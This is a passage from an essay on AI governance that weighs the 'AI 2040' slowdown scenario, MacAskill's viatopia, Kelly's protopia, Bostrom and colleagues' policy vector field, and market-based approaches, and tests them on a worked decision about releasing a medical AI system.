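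Even the limited version is hard to correct. A country can repeal a tax it regrets, but it could take its missiles back from an AI system only if the system let it. The governments could keep a way to overrule the system, but then a dictator could use it too, and preventing that was the purpose of the handover. The system would also have to decide what counted as a coup, which could determine who governed after a disputed election.

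The ending also conflicts with one of the few points the United States and China have agreed on, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. An AI system that could only refuse a launch would never start a war, but both governments would still have given up control of that decision.

Richard Ngo, who advised on the scenario, wanted a slower handover. Mowshowitz agrees and says the authors would prefer one too. If so, 2040 is a guess about what politics would allow, and readers can easily mistake it for the authors' ideal. Ngo also suggested omitting the dates. Mowshowitz replied that critics would then have mocked the authors for leaving them out.

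### What the detail gained and lost

The detail in AI 2040 exposed disagreements that a vaguer vision would have hidden. Davidson could find the problem with idle computing power only because AI 2040 specified how much the world would build. Vitalik Buterin noticed that its authors and their opponents disagree mostly about forecasts rather than treaties. The authors think superintelligence could arrive by 2030, whereas many opponents expect AI to remain an ordinary technology, and each side's policy makes sense if its forecast is right. Buterin isn't sure which forecast to believe. He suggested that the two sides agree now on warning signs, such as unemployment above 25%, that would make everyone take a slowdown more seriously. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honour such an agreement, because people have ignored many earlier red lines.

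People who already fear superintelligence made conflicting demands in response to the plan. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post wanted governments to punish researchers for spreading new discoveries, because an efficient enough method might let someone build superintelligence without a giant data centre. The plan would require companies to publish such discoveries. Others wanted a complete shutdown, which AI 2040 calls Plan S, and Kokotajlo conceded that it "might even be better". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a shutdown, doubts Plan A would work as written. He still called it the best concrete vision of a positive future he had seen, and thinks attempting it might convince leaders to stop.

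These reactions suggest that people can disagree with a plan's details and still support it. Many of the plan's firmest opponents would have objected even without the details, because they don't expect superintelligence and would oppose an expensive slowdown however briefly AI 2040 described it. Boaz Barak of OpenAI disagreed with parts of the plan but loved its emphasis on transparency and on spreading AI widely, which he might not have noticed in a general call to slow down.

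The ending probably did more harm. Kokotajlo says that many readers were "really freaked out" by its account of a transformed humanity. He is torn between thinking the authors should have left it out and thinking that readers who dislike it should work out what they want instead. The authors had already moved the division of the galaxies to an epilogue and a supplement to avoid putting off officials in Washington. A person can support chip inspections in 2029 without having any opinion on how to divide the galaxies, but putting both under one title still makes it easier for opponents to reject them together.

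The quarrel with Krier also shows that a long scenario mixing advice with prediction gives critics many chances to misread it and its authors many chances to take offence. The AI Futures Project accused Krier of misrepresenting the plan in more than a dozen places, but several commenters thought some of these were ordinary disagreements. One said the angry tone of the project's response had made them think better of Krier.

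All of this evidence comes from people who comment on AI online. Nobody has measured whether the scenario made voters or officials more willing to support a slowdown. It isn't clear that officials would read 90 pages of it. Mowshowitz expected most people to know it only as a few short claims, beginning with "slow down AI" and "make a deal with China".

### Five months later

No government or AI company appears to have adopted the plan by early December 2026. Vance read the forecast, but there is no sign that he supports the recommendation. Barak was giving his own opinion, not OpenAI's. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September covers none of the plan's main measures. In November the United States tightened its own limits on China's access to chips, which is nearly the opposite of joint control. Anthropic's training delay and waiting period that month were small steps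 in the plan's direction, but Amodei still rejects a pause.

Five months is a short time, and the scenario's own governments don't act until 2029. Kokotajlo says some researchers at AI companies are interested in one of the plan's early steps, a limit on the share of computing power that companies may use for research. He told Axios' *First look* (2026) that it is still good to recommend the right policy "even if you think that your audience is probably not going to listen". That is a fair reason to publish a plan, but a less promising start for coordination, because neither Washington nor Beijing will rely on a plan it expects the other to ignore.

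## Is there a workable middle between a blueprint and fixing one problem at a time?

The ending of *AI 2040* probably did it the most harm, as the part that comes closest to specifying a final state. Several writers accept Popper's warning about such endings but still think politics needs a direction. They doubt that fixing one urgent problem after another will be enough when AI starts to change almost everything at once.

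### Higher ground

MacAskill makes the most explicit proposal of this kind in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026). He defines viatopia ("by way of this place") as a society that is "on track for a near-best future", even if nobody yet knows what that future is. MacAskill thinks humanity can recognise a good position from which to choose a future before it is ready to choose one, just as adventurers lost in the wilderness know to climb to higher ground and look around even if they don't know where they should end up.

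To work out what that position would include, he borrows an idea from John Rawls. Rawls gave the name "primary goods" to things that rational people want whatever else they want. MacAskill's examples are health, intelligence, freedom of thought, free choice of occupation and material wealth. A future monk and a future racing driver both have a use for good health. MacAskill then asks what a whole society would want, whatever future its members had in mind, and suggests five "societal primary goods":

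- material abundance;
- scientific knowledge and technological capability;
- the ability to coordinate, so as to avoid war and other competition that destroys more than it creates;
- the ability to gain from trade;
- a very low risk of catastrophe.

A rich, safe and clever society could still choose badly, so he adds some conditions that would help it steer:

- A wide variety of futures remains possible.
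- People are able to reflect on their values, and want to.
- Better arguments and ideas win out over time in public debate.
- Decision-making helps people get what they value as fully as possible.
- These arrangements are stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them.

MacAskill calls the list provisional. The long reflection, his proposed period of safety and debate, is one form a viatopia could take. In another, communities might try different ways of living and copy whatever seemed to work, without any grand debate.

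The philosopher Thomas Nagel objected in 1973 that Rawls's primary goods are not equally useful for every way of life. Great wealth does more for someone who wants to build and travel than for someone who wants a simple life in a close community. The objection applies here too, since Amish villagers would probably say that technological capability is less useful for their way of life than for others.

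Moving from persons to societies creates a further problem. Humanity as a whole might want everything on MacAskill's list, but each country would rather its rivals had somewhat less of it, because a rival's technology may be a threat in a way that a neighbour's good health is not. Chinese progress in AI, for example, worries the American government precisely because AI is useful for almost any purpose.

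### Does a ranking need a destination?

MacAskill's main argument against fixing one problem at a time is that it gives no way to set priorities when many huge problems arrive together, or to decide whether to speed AI up or slow it down. Worse, he thinks, someone who always tackles the most urgent problem might keep choosing quick gains that damage humanity's long-term prospects.

But people often rank problems without an ideal future in mind. Doctors in an emergency department treat a heart attack before a broken wrist without needing a theory of the ideal life. Ranking harms can even be enough to choose between speed and delay. Suppose that delaying advanced AI by a year would cause 20 million more deaths, about a third of all the deaths in a year, because cures would come later. Suppose the delay would also make AI less likely to kill everyone. Since 20 million is 0.25% of 8 billion,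 the delay saves lives on average if it lowers that risk by more than a quarter of a percentage point. The hard part is estimating how much safer a year would make AI, and we can't get that estimate from a picture of a good future.

The ranking stops working when nobody is suffering. Suppose AI makes everyone healthy and comfortable, and humanity then stays as it is forever when it could have had something far better. Popper's reformer would find no urgent evil in this world, but MacAskill would see an enormous loss. MacAskill's argument therefore depends on treating a missed good as a loss that can be weighed against actual misery, which Popper refused to do. The two disagree here about values, and only partly about how to set priorities in a busy decade.

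Viatopia doesn't rank its goals either. They include both material abundance and a very low risk of catastrophe, and choosing between speed and delay means choosing which of these to put first. A viatopian needs a further rule to make that choice. The obvious candidate is to avoid irreversible losses, because a society can postpone abundance and still have it, but it can't recover from extinction. I think this is the most useful idea here, but a piecemeal reformer could adopt it without accepting the rest of viatopia.

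### One per cent a year

MacAskill treats Popper's piecemeal engineering and "protopia", a word from the futurist Kevin Kelly, as the same outlook. Critics often called Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, a technological utopian. He replied in a 2011 blog post, quoted in Eklof's *Protopia* (2024): "I have not met a utopia I would even want to live in."

Kelly expects progress to come in steps so small that people hardly notice them. Big Think gives his example of a world that gets 1% better every year. Nobody would see the difference after one year, but the world would be twice as good after 70. In an interview quoted in *Technium*, Kelly says that every new technology creates almost as many problems as it solves, so the improvement comes from the small surplus of problems solved over problems created.

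Kelly describes how things tend to get better, while Popper tells reformers what to work on. Someone persuaded by Kelly might leave a new technology alone, trusting that it will do more good than harm, whereas Popper's advice would be to work on the problems it had created.

Protopia also depends on having plenty of time. At 1% a year, a century of progress makes the world about 2.7 times better. If AI compressed that century into a decade, people would have a tenth of the time to deal with each new problem. A steady average also matters little if one bad year can permanently end progress.

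### Different starting points, the same direction

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020), Nick Bostrom, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, tried to find policy directions that people with opposed values could all accept. They borrowed the idea of a vector field from mathematics, where it attaches an arrow to every point in a space. In their version, the points are political positions, and each arrow shows how the approach of superintelligence should change the policy that someone in that position prefers.

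They write this as a function. If X is the weight somebody gives to economic equality in ordinary times, and Y is the special circumstances of superintelligence, then f<sub>Y</sub>(X) is the weight they should give it in those circumstances. The function might simply add something to X. The method works only if the function follows a pattern across ideologies. If superintelligence had unrelated implications for each ideology, the function would be just a lookup table.

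Suppose two politicians rate how strictly the government should regulate AI developers, from 0 to 10. Normally, a libertarian wants 2 and a social democrat wants 7. Both come to believe that a race will make developers careless, and each raises their number by 2, to 4 and 9. If the current rules are at 3, both will vote to tighten them, but if the rules are at 5, the libertarian will still want to loosen them. So two people can move in the same direction and still vote against each other, depending on the current rules.

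Bostrom and colleagues sort their directions into efficiency, allocation, population and process. They leave out directions that nobody would want everyone to follow. For instance, superintelligence might give each of two countries more reason to strike first, but neither would welcome a general rule to "put greater emphasis on attacking each other".

Some of the remaining directions are less neutral than they look. Bostrom and colleagues think the world should get better at preventing catastrophic coordination failures. One way is to strengthen international institutions, and another is to favour a path on which some actor gains a decisive advantage that it can use to stabilise the world. Washington and Beijing might both accept the second option in the abstract but disagree about which actor should have the advantage.

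The vector field requires less agreement than viatopia, since people don't even have to agree on a waystation. It also provides less guidance, because it shows which way to move from the present but not when to stop.

### Can a modest goal inspire anyone?

The Cambridge philosopher Stephen Cave uses the word "utopia", which MacAskill avoids. In *Principles for a New Utopianism*, Cave (2026) argues that averting an apocalypse is not enough and that people also need visions of utopia. He draws lessons from the turmoil of the twentieth century and proposes a pragmatic utopianism of humility and hope. He is also interested in how AGI could help establish the conditions for flourishing, which brings his view fairly close to viatopia.

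Cave's essay appeared on the DeepMind Institute's site, so some of the people best placed to act on it work for Google. Constantin (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* that the institute's directors expect the remaining gaps between today's systems and AGI to close soon. One of them, Shane Legg, called Amodei's proposal to slow the release of frontier models "worth considering". Humility about the destination would matter more if it led companies to slow down, since a company can admit it doesn't know what utopia looks like and still race towards it.

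A modest goal may also fail to move people. In studies by Bain and colleagues, support for a change was associated with expecting it to make people warmer and more moral, and "preserving optionality" gives people no reason to expect that. In *Utopia and the socialist imagination*, McManus (2026) reviews a book by David Albertson and Jason Blakely that defends the older, richer utopian tradition. McManus writes that utopians at their best offer "hope without guarantees", a position between blind optimism and resigned realism. On this view, the middle way is to describe a vivid future without claiming that it is certain to arrive.

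But people have sometimes made great sacrifices for thin goals. The suffragettes went to prison for the vote, which is a procedure, and they disagreed about what women should do with it. They were, however, fighting a plain injustice, which a campaign for viatopia would lack. Believers of many faiths support religious freedom, another thin goal, because each wants to live by a much fuller vision of their own. Viatopia might gain supporters in the same way. The utopia experiments give this idea some support, because the people who became keener to act had each described their own ideal society.

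### Options that close while people wait

Waiting in order to keep options open closes some options too. Bostrom and colleagues distinguish the aim that humanity eventually reaches its full potential from the aim that progress comes soon enough for people alive now to enjoy it. They say the balance between these aims depends on a person's values, and that people who care a great deal about their own survival, or their family's, may want superintelligence quickly.

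Whether delaying advanced AI benefits someone depends heavily on their age. In a rich country, roughly 5% of 80-year-olds die within a year, against about 0.1% of 25-year-olds. Suppose that advanced AI would prevent those deaths and that a year's delay would lower the risk of a fatal catastrophe by one percentage point. If each cared only about their own survival, the 25-year-old should want the delay and the 80-year-old should not. Bostrom and colleagues add in a footnote that people who care little about years far in the future might prefer superintelligence to arrive only when they are close to death, because its arrival could briefly raise the risk of dying.

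Most people also want some options, such as slavery, closed permanently. MacAskill's list includes both a wide range of possible futures and institutions that nobody can easily overturn, and these two goals are in tension. One reply is that a viatopia should close only those options that would let some people take away everyone else's. That rule handles slavery and dictatorship quite well, but it doesn't settle whether to ban superintelligence permanently, since a ban would close some futures and building it could close others.

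A reader of Forethought's newsletter wondered why a society should ever leave viatopia. Any final vision might be narrow in ways its supporters knew too little to recognise, so perhaps people should never treat any answer as final. MacAskill's definition seems to permit this, if a society that never settles can still count as near-best. But a rule against settling is itself a permanent choice, and some people would find it intolerable.

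### Who would agree to reflect?

Most people seldom worry about the distant future, and in *Viatopia and Buy-In*, Arel (2025) accepts that using superintelligence to decide it is far outside what most would consider. They would have to be persuaded to reflect before making any large change that is hard to reverse, and then to act on the conclusions.

Arel answers that most people are "satisficers", who stop wanting more once their main needs and desires are met. Advanced AI could satisfy them easily. Governments could meanwhile slow down dangerous or unpredictable uses of AI and speed up others, such as those that improve health, education and government. Society would then gradually move towards careful reflection, even if not everyone cared about it at the start.

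This may be right about most people, but a single ambitious government could spoil the arrangement, and a contented public would have little reason to stop that government. The plan is also hard to reconcile with Popper, who distrusted even gentle persuasion by people who were sure of the answer. Arel doesn't want to hide the aim and hopes that AI companies will explain it to the public. But the public could then reject it, which brings back the original difficulty.

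The companies may not be reliable supporters either. Arel points out that Altman, Musk, Hassabis and others signed the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, which called for planning for advanced AI with care to match its importance. They have spent much of the time since racing each other. Arel concedes that some of their talk may be "safety washing". He also concedes that a country that adopted viatopia alone might become uncompetitive. Viatopia therefore needs international cooperation before it can begin, although the ability to coordinate is one of the things it is supposed to provide.

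Another of Forethought's readers objected to the word "we". This reader argued that if humanity were capable of a productive discussion about where to go, it would have had one already, and that expecting a useful consensus is "an intellectual utopianism in itself". That is too strong, because people can agree on a particular safeguard without agreeing on an overall purpose, as Sunstein's judges do. The objection works much better against the long reflection, which is supposed to end in an answer.

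Arel mentions Owen Cotton-Barratt's less demanding version, in which people reflect carefully at every step and never hold one final debate. This would be far easier to start, but it is hard to tell apart from piecemeal engineering done well.

### Leaving it to markets

Perhaps society needs no viatopia and could keep its current system. Markets let people with different aims cooperate, and a government can tax or forbid the harmful results one by one. Arel thinks that liberal democracy and capitalism, with some safeguards against the worst catastrophes, might work with enough help. The worry is that AI would speed up the good parts of this system and also the bad ones, including addictive products, dangerous research and organisations that mainly want power.

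Regulators could treat each of these as a harm without any vision of the future. The case for markets is weakest where a company could cause more damage than it could pay for. Suppose a firm worth $1 trillion runs a 1% risk of doing $500 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $5 trillion, but the firm can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $10 billion, or one five-hundredth of the expected harm. Licences and compulsory inspections could correct this, as they do for nuclear reactors.

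A second weakness is that markets respond to people who have money. If human labour loses most of its value, people without savings will have little influence over what companies produce unless governments redistribute income. Redistribution, too, is a familiar kind of remedy, so the defenders of markets have a good case that no shared vision is necessary in principle. But they need to show that present-day governments can write and enforce such rules in time, against companies that may soon be richer than most countries.

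### One medical decision, made three ways

The differences between these approaches are easier to see in a single decision. Suppose a company has an AI system that chooses cancer treatments, and regulators must decide whether to delay it for a year of further tests. If the system works, using it everywhere would save 20,000 lives in that year. But there is a 10% chance that it has a hidden fault, which would kill 50,000 people over the year if nobody noticed it.

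One blueprint might be a society in which AI runs all medicine by 2035. Its supporters would release a medical AI system everywhere and start rebuilding hospitals around it. People whose blueprint has human doctors making every decision would refuse the system however well it worked. Both groups would decide based on the society they want to end up with and would hardly consider the patients.

A piecemeal reformer would try the system in a tenth of the hospitals for three months, and extend it to the rest if no fault appeared. Assuming the trial reliably exposes a fault, the numbers favour this:

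| Decision | Expected lives saved in the year | Deaths if the system is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Delay for a year | 0 | 0 |
| Release everywhere now | 13,000 | 50,000 |
| Trial first, then release | 13,825 | 1,250 |

A viatopian would choose the trial as well. Nothing about it threatens humanity's ability to change course, so the larger framework adds nothing.

Now suppose the system is a general model of biology that could also help someone design a pathogen. The viatopian would let hospitals use it under supervision but would not let the company publish the weights, because nobody can recall them once they are public. A piecemeal reformer would agree if they were willing to count an attack that has never happened as an urgent evil. Popper's reasons for trusting agreement about evils apply mostly to evils that people have already experienced, so a strict follower of his might take longer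 to agree.

People who hold these views would judge a treatment that stops ageing quite differently. The piecemeal reformer would readily favour it, because ageing causes most deaths and the treatment would prevent them. The viatopian would notice that dictators now lose power partly because they die. A ruler who never aged might hold a country forever, which is the kind of permanent outcome viatopia is meant to prevent. Someone who took the long reflection very seriously might want to withhold the treatment until humanity had thought this through, even though millions of people would die in the meantime.

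Popper's rule against sacrificing one generation for later ones would forbid that. A more moderate viatopian could release the treatment while pushing for strict term limits, and Popper would probably not object. But the countries that most need term limits are the least likely to adopt them, so this viatopian would still have to decide whether to release the treatment in those countries.
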